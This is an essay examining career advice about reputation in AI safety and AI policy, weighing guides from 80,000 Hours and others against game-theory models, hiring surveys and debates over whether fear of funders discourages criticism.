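# Career advice about reputation in AI safety and AI policy

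## What do the career guides say about reputation?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, whether because people lose control of a system or because someone misuses it. Some of the work is technical, such as testing what models can do, studying how they work inside and trying to make their behaviour more reliable. AI policy overlaps with AI safety and deals with the laws, standards and institutions that govern the technology. Much of the written career advice for both fields comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with roots in effective altruism. That movement aims to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, and it has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. The career advice often discusses reputation, meaning what people who may hire, fund or consult someone believe about that person's competence and conduct.

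Employers in the field include AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and governments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams. Nonprofits such as METR and Epoch AI evaluate models and forecast progress. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) work on policy, as do larger think tanks such as RAND. Britain has an AI Security Institute, the United States has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and staff in Congress and the federal agencies work on AI among many other issues. A few large funders, chiefly Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), pay for much of the nonprofit work.

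In *Building the field of AI safety*, a career review that 80,000 Hours published in April 2026, Aaron Gertler estimates that the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. The later figure is probably a minimum, because Gertler also reports that nearly 1,000 former students of one course provider, BlueDot Impact, now have full-time AI safety jobs, and it seems unlikely that BlueDot taught almost everyone in the field. By comparison, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) conservatively estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers.

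So "small" still describes the group that hires in 2026, but no longer the group that wants to be hired. Two organisations that support newcomers, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that around 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows this year, and one round of a policy fellowship at IAPS drew thousands of applications. Most applicants will be strangers to the people who read their applications.

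### Trust as a qualification in Washington

The career guides give their firmest advice about reputation when they discuss government. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a 2026 review, says that political and relationship-building skills "matter as much as subject-matter expertise". Its reasoning is that politicians and officials have no time to master every issue, so they rely on people they trust to help them form a view, and they settle many things in informal conversation. To become one of those trusted people, someone needs to be likeable and trustworthy as well as know the subject. 80,000 Hours adds that merit is not the only driver of success in Washington, and suggests that people who find the networking and status-seeking draining consider research or technical governance instead.

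According to that claim, relationships matter as much as expertise. The remark about merit is even weaker, since it would be true of most workplaces.

The strongest wording appears in *The US AI policy landscape*, 80,000 Hours' November 2025 guide to the institutions where a newcomer might work. It calls policy "highly network-driven" and says of Congress that "your reputation and relationships often matter more than your title". This means that a junior staffer whom other offices trust may get more done than a senior one whom they don't. The claim is only about what is often true in Congress, and it doesn't compare reputation or relationships with expertise.

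TechCongress, which runs a fellowship that brings technologists into Congress, published similar advice in December 2025. In *How Can Engineers Break Into Tech Policy?*, Emmy Ly writes that "policy careers are built on relationships" and that these will open doors "just as much as the content you study". Ly was a communications intern who had talked to congressional staff, think tank researchers and people at nonprofits, so the article is a newcomer's report of what insiders told her. Neither Ly nor 80,000 Hours cites any measurement for this advice, and 80,000 Hours labels its review of government work a "medium-depth investigation". The two guides agree, but they rely on the impressions of people who know the field rather than on findings about who got which job.

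American University's *Social Aspects of Communication*, which offers guidance for scientists, similarly says that a policymaker's trust can come from a good name among policymakers in general or from a history of productive dealings with the particular office. The second route is open to people who aren't widely known. For a junior staffer, whose bosses may not want to see staff opinions online, being known can simply mean that a few people will vouch for them, such as a former supervisor or a researcher who once needed a quick answer and got a good one. *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy*, a guide from the website Emerging Tech Policy Careers, suggests internships partly because colleagues and supervisors can recommend an intern for later opportunities. *How to shape policy from outside government*, from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs that website,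 says that the best ideas on working in the field "tend to travel through closed networks".

The warning not to burn bridges, meaning not to end a working relationship in a way that rules out later help, hiring or cooperation, is part of general Washington lore. The phrase does not appear in the 80,000 Hours guides or in Ly's article, but three pieces about Washington, none of them about AI, give this warning or a similar one. PCDN, a careers site, carries it in advice from a Capitol Hill veteran named Toma, who writes that "Washington is a very small place" and that an opponent on one project could be a strategic ally on another. The Daily Signal's *Getting It Right*, written for interns in the capital, says that Washington is a small town where people talk and reputations suffer, though it warns against foolish behaviour rather than disagreement. Arshi Siddiqui's 2018 opinion piece, *This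 Is DC's Unsung Skill, From the Capitol to K Street*, cautions that nobody in Washington can take second and third chances for granted.

Toma's version of "don't burn bridges" takes for granted that people will work against each other. She advises against opposing someone in a way that prevents the two from working together next year, but she does not tell newcomers to avoid opposing anyone at all.

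### Party as part of a reputation

In Washington, reputation also includes party affiliation. 80,000 Hours warns that past association with one party, including donations, effectively ties a person to that party for many roles, and may rule them out for political appointments while the other party holds the White House. In its landscape guide, 80,000 Hours mentions large signals of affiliation, such as interning in a congressional office or giving to a campaign, and smaller ones, such as registering with a party or joining a partisan student group. How much these signals matter depends on the employer. Congressional staff almost always pick a party and stay with it, while career civil servants serve under presidents of both parties. Think tanks may be partisan or not. In *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, a newsletter piece from February 2026, 80,000 Hours writes that affiliation can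 be a prerequisite for some jobs and a barrier for others.

Unlike a reputation for honesty, which is useful with everyone, a reputation as a loyal Democrat or Republican helps with one party and hurts with the other, and elections decide which party has the jobs. Staying neutral is not obviously right, either. The 80,000 Hours review that warns about lock-in also recommends campaign work as a route to a congressional job, and the organization's landscape guide says the loss of flexibility can often be worth it. Ly urges readers to talk to people across political lines, which they can still do with a party affiliation, since it limits who will hire them much more than who will talk to them.

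### The cooperative norms

The fullest account of how to behave is in 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, which is about harm that well-meaning people do to their own cause, not about getting hired. One of its remedies is for people working on the same problem to follow five cooperative norms. They should be honest and have high integrity, which includes keeping agreements and following commonly accepted rules. They should be helpful, even when helping brings them no immediate return. They should be able to compromise and trade, by doing things that others value or avoiding things that others regard as very bad, even when that isn't what looks best to them. They should be polite and respectful, to avoid needless drama. Finally, they should be judicious, meaning willing to withdraw cooperation from people who break the norms.

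The first four items on the list are ordinary good manners. The last, judiciousness, means treating people differently according to their past conduct, which requires knowing what that conduct was. Reputation helps provide that knowledge, roughly as one would expect from the theory of repeated games.

80,000 Hours writes that violating some of these norms, "even making enemies", does not always make an action a bad idea overall, and gives certain cases of civil disobedience as an example. But it thinks uncooperative acts dramatically raise the chance of doing more harm than good, so anyone considering one needs stronger evidence than usual and should probably have systematically tried other options first.

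### Being trustworthy, being known and protecting the field

People use "reputation" for three pieces of advice, each with different reasons behind it. One is to behave in a trustworthy way, as the cooperative norms describe. Another is to be known. 80,000 Hours tells people who want government jobs to write online about AI policy, go to conferences and get used to networking. It says that 20 to 30 informational coffee chats isn't unusual for someone trying to enter a new policy field in Washington. Once they are hired, it advises them to comment on draft reports and get themselves into meetings, "building a reputation as someone worth consulting".

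The remaining piece of advice is to protect the field's reputation, meaning what outsiders believe about AI safety as a whole. 80,000 Hours gives the example of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said that he was practising effective altruism by earning money to give away, and his disgrace set back every area he had associated himself with. People can also do smaller damage without committing fraud. If someone pitches a half-considered plan to every rich donor they can reach and comes across as naive, those donors may take fewer meetings with the next person who has a similar idea. If a researcher publishes many mediocre papers, a promising student who discovers the subject through one of them may choose another field. 80,000 Hours thinks that policy and strategy for transformative AI may be the riskiest area it recommends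 in this respect, because people dispute whether the problem is legitimate, the field has no settled reputation yet and success is hard to measure. Its review of government work adds that tying AI safety to one ideological camp makes it easier for opponents to dismiss.

It also warns against taking this too far, since perfectionism can hold back useful work and a person's effect on the field's standing is one consideration among many. This concern also matters less as a field becomes large and well established, so the growth from a few dozen people to over a thousand should already have weakened this advice somewhat.

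Bankman-Fried was extremely well known but not trustworthy. A careful researcher at an obscure organisation may be entirely trustworthy and get no benefit from it, because nobody in a position to hire has noticed. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader commenting on *Sudhanshu Kasewa's quick takes* complained that building a reputation for trustworthiness "might take an inordinately long time" for anyone not already well known in effective altruist or rationalist circles. The reply conceded that it can take time. Anyone can be trustworthy, but becoming known depends on having free evenings, living in the right city and whom one knew at university.

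Becoming known can also conflict with protecting the field. A student who follows the advice to write publicly about AI policy will at first produce mostly middling work, which the article on accidental harm advises people to be wary of spreading. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing work privately with a chosen group when in doubt. This protects the field well enough, but it helps the student only if the group includes someone who hires. Honesty can also damage the field's reputation when the truth is unflattering.

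### Washington and the research world

This advice is mostly for policy careers, and there is fair reason to expect technical research to be different. A stranger can judge a paper's author by reading the paper and running the code, whereas outsiders may never learn who drafted an internal memo to a senator. Gertler says fieldbuilding (recruiting, training and organising people for AI safety) can be awkward for a career because fieldbuilders may finish with little to show, while research has concrete outputs and policy work often gets media coverage. Policy jobs also vary, and 80,000 Hours notes that technical expertise counts for more in think tanks and federal agencies than in most congressional jobs.

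The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Gertler also observes that AI safety is "densely connected" and that "a strong reputation spreads quickly" in it, with no exception for researchers. A 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises, describes a community of close-knit networks that relies heavily on trust and reputation. However, Ahmed and colleagues studied forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, so their evidence is about whose ideas get attention and bears only indirectly on whose applications do. Interviews about hiring, conducted in late 2025 by MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, suggest that employers learn more from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement than from a list of publications.

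## Why would a good name count for more in a small field, and does hiring bear this out?

The usual explanation comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, an article on how people with common aims can coordinate, starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which police hold two bank robbers in separate cells. If both stay silent, they go free and split a million dollars. If only one informs, the informer goes free with the whole million and the other gets ten years. If both inform, each gets five years. Each robber is better off informing whatever the other does, so if both follow this reasoning, both go to prison.

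Helping colleagues can have the same structure. In a single exchange, the best outcome for either person is to accept help and give none.

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other over many rounds. The highest scorer was "tit for tat", which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It can at best tie with any one opponent, but it does well across a tournament because it cooperates with other cooperative programs and punishes cheats at once. Axelrod also ran a version in which successful programs multiplied, and the cooperative ones became more and more common. Later research suggested that letting a first offence pass ("tit for two tats") is sometimes better because it avoids endless retaliation, though aggressive programs can exploit it more easily.

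Axelrod's tournament results don't depend on the size of the field. They require only that the same two players meet again, and his programs did not know how an opponent had behaved in other games. 80,000 Hours adds that in real life, if you cheat one person, "others will find out", so you have more to lose by cheating, especially in a tight-knit community. That is plausible, but the tournaments did not test it, and 80,000 Hours grants that it's difficult to know how well they model real life.

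*Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* offers some separate evidence that being rated by strangers works differently from dealing repeatedly with one partner. In Kuwabara's simulated online market, reputation systems could make people more trusting and trustworthy in general, but repeated dealings with the same partner did not.

### A worked example

The numbers here are purely illustrative. Two people can each cooperate or cheat, and they score as follows.

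| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | You 0, partner 5 |
| **You cheat** | You 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

Cheating a partner who cooperates earns you 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Suppose you will later work once with each of 20 other people, and anyone who has heard about the cheating won't cooperate, so you get 1 from them instead of 3, a loss of 2. If one of the 20 hears, the loss cancels the gain, so cheating leaves you worse off once more than 5% of them hear. If half of them hear, you lose a total of 20, compared with the 2 you gained.

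A career may contain about 20 important working relationships whether the field has 500 people in it or 500,000, but the size of the field affects how many of those 20 people hear that you cheated someone. In the larger field most of them will know nothing about you, while in the smaller one several probably know the person you cheated. The threshold also depends on the number of later partners. With 100 of them it falls to 1%, so a newcomer has more to lose than someone about to retire.

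This model doesn't account for false reports. If someone falsely reports that you cheated and half of the 20 people believe it, you lose the same 20 as someone who did cheat, but without having gained the 2, so you end up slightly worse off.

Tit for tat can't make this mistake, since it responds only to what its opponent did to it. The mistake also won't easily correct itself, because the ten people who shun you never work with you and so never find out that they each got 1 where they could have had 3. Forgiving a first offence helps little if the "second offence" is the same rumour from another person. An eBay seller can read their own feedback score, but someone in a professional field usually can't see what others say about them and so can't dispute it.

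### Four effects, and what size does to them

The arithmetic above covers only what happens to the person who misbehaves. In *Considering Considerateness*, Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt argue that members of a community trying to do good should be more considerate than ordinary morality requires. They wrote the paper for the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the movement. Considerate or inconsiderate behaviour affects your own reputation within the community, how far its members trust one another, what outsiders think of it, and how much trust there is in society at large. The effect on society seems the most speculative, and in an extract published by Giving Compass the paper claims an outsized effect there only "in some circumstances". As 80,000 Hours points out, a selfish person would care only about their own reputation, while someone who shares the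 community's aims has reason to care about all four effects.

As a field grows, these effects needn't change in the same way. In the podcast interview *Stefan Schubert on why it's a bad idea to break the rules* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Schubert says that a good reputation is especially important in "quite small and tightly knit communities". Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, argues that a lie does more harm to a community's reputation when the community is larger. If a member exaggerates to win a donation, the lie reduces trust in ten people in a movement of ten and a hundred people in a movement of a hundred, but the donation is no bigger. Schubert broadly agrees.

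That reasoning seems wrong to assume that one lie does the same damage to each member regardless of the group's size. A donor learns much more about a group from catching one liar among ten people than from catching one among a thousand. So the growth of AI safety doesn't obviously strengthen the communal argument for a good name, and it probably weakens the personal one, since news reaches a smaller share of the field.

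### Why employers ask people they trust

Employers worry about competence as well as cheating. Most candidates are honest, but it is harder to tell whether they are any good. 80,000 Hours contrasts simple goods such as apples and pencils, which a buyer can check, with research and management, whose quality is hard to judge in advance. After hiring, a manager can't watch everything, so an employee whose aims differ slightly from the employer's may do something quite different from what the employer wanted. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. 80,000 Hours gives the example of divorce lawyers, whose hourly pay rewards them for prolonging the dispute.

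The MATS Research interviews, with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, give the fullest recent account of how AI safety employers hire. Organisations are short of senior people who can supervise juniors, so they look for hires who need little supervision, and they feel they must avoid hiring mistakes. They therefore rely heavily on endorsements from trusted colleagues and on their own experience of working with a candidate. Ordinary academic references count for little with them, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

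The repeated game also makes references more reliable. *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* compares a small professional world to the market for senior legal executives, where a recruiter knows people who have worked with a given candidate and can expect the truth from them, because they will all have to deal with each other again. It seems obvious that a referee who oversells a weak candidate will be trusted less next time. But if a reference depends partly on the referee's own reputation, an excellent student with an unknown supervisor is at a disadvantage.

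MATS acknowledges that its account of the interviews synthesizes impressions without counts, and that few of the interviews concerned policy roles. MATS also runs fellowships whose mentors write this kind of reference. A reference from someone who supervised a candidate for three months is closer to evidence about the candidate's work than to a general good name.

Two other groups asked employers similar questions and heard more about work that strangers can inspect. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Benjamin Todd and a colleague surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. The leaders strongly emphasised publishing work such as projects, blog posts and videos, because it shows employers that a person is able, energetic and reasonable. They also recommended networking, especially in Washington. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* puts a strong track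 record and real concern about AI risk first. Its sketches of ideal candidates mention a professional network for research and policy leads, but not for engineers or communications leads. Neither summary reports how many employers gave each answer, and BlueDot's ends by recommending its own course.

### Jobs that nobody advertises

Reputation should matter most in a closed hiring round, where an employer never advertises the job and considers a few candidates found through referrals. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, gergo (2025), who writes a blog about building the field, "wouldn't be surprised" if 30–50% of paid roles in the movement bypass traditional open rounds. gergo offers no data for this guess and says that the exact figure is hard to know.

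Besides closed rounds, the 30–50% guess includes volunteers whose work turns into a paid job, contractors who do well and get hired, and people who raise money for their own projects. Volunteers and contractors get in because an employer has seen their work, so the share of jobs that depend on a referral must be smaller.

gergo's explanation is mostly about cost. Open rounds take a lot of staff time, and in a small community hiring managers can find most of the eligible people through their contacts, or think they can. gergo believes that the community relies too much on personal connections and expects open rounds to become more common as it grows. One hiring manager who replied to the post had already made an effort to recruit beyond insiders.

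Another reader agreed with the overall guess but thought it varied greatly with seniority, estimating that more than 80% of senior hires and about 20% of junior hires happen without a public posting. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* similarly reports that employers often say they would love to hire very experienced people but may not often advertise such roles. If the reader's estimate is roughly right, most jobs open to newcomers, the main audience for career guides, are advertised.

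### What work tests can correct

Open hiring rounds give employers ways to judge people besides reputation. gergo describes rounds with several interviews, timed and often paid work tests, and trials lasting a day or even a week. In a work test, candidates do a sample of the job, so an unknown candidate can beat a well-connected one.

*New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 25 interviews, reports that one organisation saw candidates with impressive operations CVs do surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well. This is only one organisation's recollection, but it shows how a test can overturn a first impression. Some of the employers MATS interviewed wanted four-week trials purely to assess people, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates as a longer fellowship does.

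Tests only help candidates who get far enough to take them, though. One organisation in *New talent is coming to AI safety* received 670 applications for a single post, and one interviewee put the time spent on each CV at 30 seconds. Five people involved in hiring described screening questions about values that in practice measured familiarity with the community, such as which events and programmes a candidate had attended. Tests can also take up a lot of a candidate's time. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests, for a job managing a small team.

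Of the 25 people interviewed, 18 were experienced professionals trying to enter the field and only seven were on the employers' side. Most of the 18 had come forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so they may well be more frustrated than the average applicant. Even so, they mostly describe being unknown or unfamiliar to employers, and hardly mention being known as untrustworthy.

### Referrals in Congress

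Congress seems to rely on personal recommendation more openly. Thomas and Clein analysed interviews with 74 congressional staff that their organisation, Leadership Connect, had published since 2023. The interviewees held ten kinds of job, from staff assistant to chief of staff. Most had started with an internship, which either became a job or led to a referral from a former supervisor. Thomas and Clein conclude that Congress "runs on relationships more than on process" and has no formal system for matching people to vacancies.

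There is no breakdown of how many of the 74 got in through a referral and how many simply stayed on where they had interned. Everyone interviewed had found a job, so there is also no comparison with interns who had equally good contacts and failed. Some staff still struggled to find work. Nicolas Landriel applied for more than 100 positions and lived on savings for a month in Washington before finding one. Staff often attributed their promotions to things they had done, such as covering a vacancy or taking on an extra issue, and seldom to length of service alone.

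A contact can matter a great deal even when no one asks about the candidate's character. After a three-month search, one junior staffer emailed an acquaintance in Congress about a vacancy and learned of another, unadvertised one in the acquaintance's own office. The staffer got that job, and the office never contacted any references.

### The LinkedIn experiment

All this evidence comes from people's accounts of how hiring works, so a causal test has to come from outside AI safety. In 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn ran experiments that randomly varied the new contacts suggested by its "People You May Know" feature. The suggestions steered some members towards strong ties, meaning people with whom they already shared many contacts, and others towards weak ones. The 2015 experiments involved over 4 million members and created about 19 million connections. The 2019 experiments involved over 16 million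 members and created about 2 billion connections, and during them LinkedIn recorded more than 70 million job applications and 600,000 new jobs.

Researchers from LinkedIn and several universities then looked for cases in which a member joined a company where a contact had already been working for at least a year, and the two had been connected for at least a year beforehand. Simple correlations suggested that close contacts helped most, but the random variation suggested otherwise. A new tie was more likely to lead to a job the more contacts the two people shared, up to about ten, after which the likelihood fell. Ties between people who messaged each other least often helped most. Any single tie had well below a 1% chance of leading to a job.

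This finding and what MATS heard are probably about different stages of getting a job, though they seem to conflict because a colleague who can vouch for someone's work is a strong tie. A distant acquaintance hears about vacancies that a person's close friends don't, while a former supervisor can tell an employer whether to hire that person. The experiment couldn't detect whether anyone made a recommendation, only that two connected people ended up at the same company, so it is hardly evidence about reputation. It is still good evidence that new acquaintances help people find work, especially since weak ties also produced more applications in the more digital industries.

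In a small field where everyone knows everyone, most pairs of people probably share more than ten contacts. News about a person's conduct travels quickly there, but each additional acquaintance in the field may bring little new information about jobs.

### Does a bad name keep people out?

Evidence that contacts help people get hired doesn't show that a bad reputation stops them from being hired. Someone without contacts and someone with a bad reputation may both fail to get a job, but for different reasons and with different remedies. *Thank You For Your Time*, a study of job seekers in effective altruism, found that 89% of survey respondents had negative feelings about their search, and people interviewed for it mentioned lacking the "right" connections, which is a complaint about being unknown. None of the surveys and interviews described here measured how many candidates employers rejected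 after hearing something bad about them.

Such cases would be hard to count, because a person dropped from consideration in a closed hiring round never learns that they were considered. One interviewee in *New talent is coming to AI safety* held back feedback about an organisation's hiring because the same organisation might later act as a reference, which shows that the worry exists but not that it is justified.

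There is still some reason to expect a bad report to do harm. In the payoff model, a partner who shuns an innocent person loses 2, but an employer with plenty of good applicants may lose nothing. One hiring manager said that at least 20 candidates in a typical round looked ready to advance. With 19 others to choose from, an employer can easily drop a candidate someone has expressed a doubt about, while checking whether the doubt is fair takes time. Several people also told the same interviewers that AI safety organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. Such an employer has little incentive to give anyone the benefit of the doubt, though how often this decides who gets a job is unknown.

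## Does the advice discourage criticism?

If an employer with plenty of good applicants can drop someone because one person expressed a doubt about them, it matters what those doubts are about. In game theory, the repeated prisoner's dilemma assumes that everyone can tell cheating from cooperation. In a real field, some people will see public criticism of their organisation as a kind of cheating, because it loses them donors or recruits, and will warn their friends about the critic as they would about someone who broke an agreement. Gossip then discourages disagreement as well as cheating. A newcomer who has read that the field is small and that people talk about each other may decide to keep quiet, even though no guide says to.

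Critics of the field use the term "chilling effect" for people withholding criticism because they fear the consequences, whether or not the fear is justified. Dent (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that three safety researchers fired by OpenAI used the word "chilling" about their dismissals.

### A criticism that nobody makes

As an invented example, suppose one of the 50 people in a field notices a flaw in a large organisation's plans. Pointing it out in public would be worth 100 to the field, or 2 to each member, including the critic. The critic thinks there is a 10% chance that someone important will take offence, in which case the critic would lose jobs and grants worth 40. That is an expected loss of 4 against a gain of 2, so a critic who thinks only of their own career says nothing. The field then misses an expected net gain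 of 96, which is the benefit of 100 minus the critic's expected loss of 4.

The critic would speak if they believed the chance of punishment was below 5%. If the true chance is 1%, speaking would leave them 1.6 better off, but they will still keep quiet if they believe it is 10%. So there can be a chilling effect even if no one has ever retaliated. Growth in the field wouldn't obviously remove this effect. In a field of 1,000 people, the critic's share of the benefit is only 0.1, so they would speak only if they believed the chance of punishment was below 0.25%.

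Many people in AI safety care about more than their own careers, and someone who counts the whole field's gain should speak up even if they are certain to lose the 40. But they can talk themselves out of it by counting the value of their future work. If they expect that work to be worth 2,000 to the world, a 10% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 200, which is more than the criticism is worth. This reasoning is sometimes correct, but people can use it as an excuse to avoid an awkward conversation.

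The example depends on the criticism being right. Some criticism is wrong, and making it risky to speak will deter some of that criticism. But the risk deters the people with the most to lose, who don't necessarily have the worst arguments.

### Fear of funders

The best-known complaint of this kind came from Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Their paper "Democratising Risk", released in late 2021, argued that the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, lacked a rigorous and safe method. They wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. They said that some people, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear it would offend funders. These scholars told them privately that criticising central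 figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether the fear was warranted.

One commenter, who had spent three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism and heard many private conversations among leaders and funders, had looked for a clear case of retaliation against critics and found none. The commenter disclosed that they were about to start a job at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had steadily funded one author's institute, which employed dozens of researchers. It seemed not to have funded the other author's institute for years, so it had little funding there to cut.

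The author who replied for the paper conceded most of this. The senior scholars had offered no convincing evidence, and the author's own experience of Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite of what the scholars feared. But the scholars had influence over junior researchers' funding and jobs, and they had acted on their belief. Even if Open Philanthropy would never have punished anyone, people lower down were discouraging criticism on its behalf. This seems to me the most useful point in the exchange, because it means that criticism can be discouraged even when a funder's intentions are good. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, responded by offering to fund critical work, which addresses the funder's part of the problem but doesn't stop nervous supervisors from discouraging their students.

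Ozzie Gooen, who works on evaluating projects in effective altruism, discussed the subject in a 2023 forum post, "Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA". Gooen had done some funding work and knew many funders personally, but they still made him very nervous. There are few funders and their opinions seem highly correlated, so upsetting one can feel like losing access to almost every senior role. He suspected that the people best placed to give good criticism mostly stay quiet, while the loudest critics have less to lose and often know less. He also asked whether an employee should be honest if there is a roughly 3% chance that a manager will resent it. At 3%, the critic in the example above would come out slightly ahead, with an expected loss of 1.2 against a gain of 2, and would be worse off for speaking only if the harm from resentment exceeded about 67. That harm is hard to estimate,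 though, since a manager who resents someone may never tell them.

Gooen drew on anecdotes and did not try to show how severe the problem was. The comments were mixed. A blogger who regularly criticises effective altruism reported being frightened at times, but also being invited often to speak at its events and finding it more tolerant than many other communities. Another critic said that many people privately doubt longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, but decide it would be unwise to say so. He added that people with power may assume everyone feels free to speak because they themselves feel comfortable, as do their colleagues, who mostly agree with them.

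*The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism* (Gaensbauer, 2022) makes a stronger claim, that people interpret even mild suggestions as sabotage. Gaensbauer asked a friend what would happen if someone told an organisation that 60% of its work couldn't be better, that 20% needed a small change, and that they were curious about the reasons for the other 20%. The friend thought a person might get away with it, but "it would be hard". Gaensbauer acknowledges that the post gives no specific incident.

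Several readers had never encountered the problem. One had seen a group present substantial criticism to an organisation, which responded respectfully and made substantial reforms, though that reader's examples were mostly of private criticism about tactics. Another asked for survey data and offered a small bet that Gaensbauer's unwritten articles would be well received. The bet would have tested how forum readers vote, which doesn't show how employers hire. A third found apathy much more common than hostility. That would change the worked example considerably, because if organisations ignore outside criticism, it doesn't produce the benefit of 100, and there is little reason to take even a tiny risk.

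### Is the danger exaggerated?

In January 2023, a member of staff at LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, argued that people overestimate both the likelihood and the cost of losing funding for speaking out, and underestimate the harm of silence. The post, *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, says that most good-faith critics who worry that a funder will think less of them have impostor syndrome. It adds that, even assuming the worst, "you should pay those costs". If a funder does punish accurate criticism, other people can respond only if they have seen both the criticism and the punishment.

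Acting on this last argument helps the community more than it helps the first critic. The writer, then a mid-career software engineer who could return to industry, acknowledged that others lack this fallback, and therefore asked people to support critics who suffer for rigorous work, perhaps with prizes afterward. In the worked example, a reliable reward of a little over 2 would change the critic's decision, a small amount compared with the criticism's value of 100.

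A commenter on the post had once attributed such fears to social anxiety, but decided the fears were more justified than they had seemed after a self-described longtermist organisation turned the commenter down for not being convinced of longtermism. The commenter had explained their doubts in a published critique. They thought the organisation had behaved kindly and professionally. I hesitate to call this retaliation, since an employer may reasonably want staff who share its aims, but that distinction is little comfort to someone deciding whether to publish their doubts.

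One forum user suggested that a few claims of retaliation lead people to post anonymously, that the anonymous posts make the claims look true, and that more people then hide their names. Another suspected that some people cite professional retaliation because it earns sympathy, when they really fear looking foolish. Both may well be right about some cases, but neither could measure how many.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is a more recent account of the AI safety field itself. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, and funders, researchers and company staff in the San Francisco Bay Area are often one another's friends, colleagues or partners. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity because of concerns about professional retaliation, described an elaborate company review of papers and blog posts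 that focused mostly on how they would look. The review affected which projects people were willing to start. However, this was a company protecting its image, and the rest of the field may behave differently. Transformer's sources said that people generally handle conflicts between safety researchers and AI companies in good faith.

The article also contains some evidence against the fear. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, publicly called one of the field's most popular research programmes misguided and attributed its popularity partly to grantmakers. Transformer published an article about the dangers of a few donors and friends setting the field's priorities, even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder. But an organisation's director and an established publication are much harder to ignore than a student applying for a first fellowship.

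### What the surveys measure

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. The agency published the results on its own blog, so I would put little weight on the exact numbers. The survey also covers AI workers in general, and it would count someone who let an exaggerated accuracy figure pass in a meeting alongside someone who feared a catastrophe.

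*Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports a survey closer to the field, which Rethink Priorities ran with 398 people in effective altruism around the end of 2023. Most respondents trusted 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism. However, 41% agreed at least somewhat that the movement had a vacuum of leadership, and a fifth of those who gave reasons for dissatisfaction named leadership as a very important reason. The reported results include no question about fear of criticising, and the trust results don't settle the matter, because someone can trust an organisation to spend money well and still not want to annoy it. People who had left in frustration were also less likely to answer the survey.

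Two surveys could help fill the gap. Hartree (2026), in *"Prestige Tax"*, asked junior staff at AI safety organisations what they withhold from their seniors and why. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has invited company insiders to answer anonymously about barriers to speaking up. Even a high rate of silence in either survey would need to be compared with rates in other fields, because silence is common at work. Hartree cites a 2003 study in which 85% of employees had withheld important information from supervisors. Schalin (2025) reports in *The Scientific Mind* that almost a quarter of the American scientists surveyed worried about speaking freely on their own area of expertise, and that the worry was more common among the young. Even if silence is no more common in AI safety than in other professions, it might still be a serious problem there, because the field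 depends so heavily on people noticing mistakes.

A survey of people's fear of speaking out can't measure how often critics actually suffer for it. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes one AI company insider who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", and subtle consequences leave the least evidence.

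### Honesty, tact and silence

Much of the disagreement comes from treating honesty, tact and silence as the same thing. Honesty means not deceiving people, tact means choosing when and how to say something, and silence means not saying it. The career guides recommend honesty and tact, while their critics fear that readers will learn to stay silent.

For *Anonymous contributors answer*, 80,000 Hours asked people whose work it respected how candid high-profile people should be. Under the heading "The devious don't win out", one contributor says that people overestimate both the rewards of playing politics and the pain of being honest, and that schemers at big companies tend to get nowhere. Another contributor knows many people who suffered badly, including from threats, for making considered but controversial public statements, and so can't ask everyone to be fully forthright.

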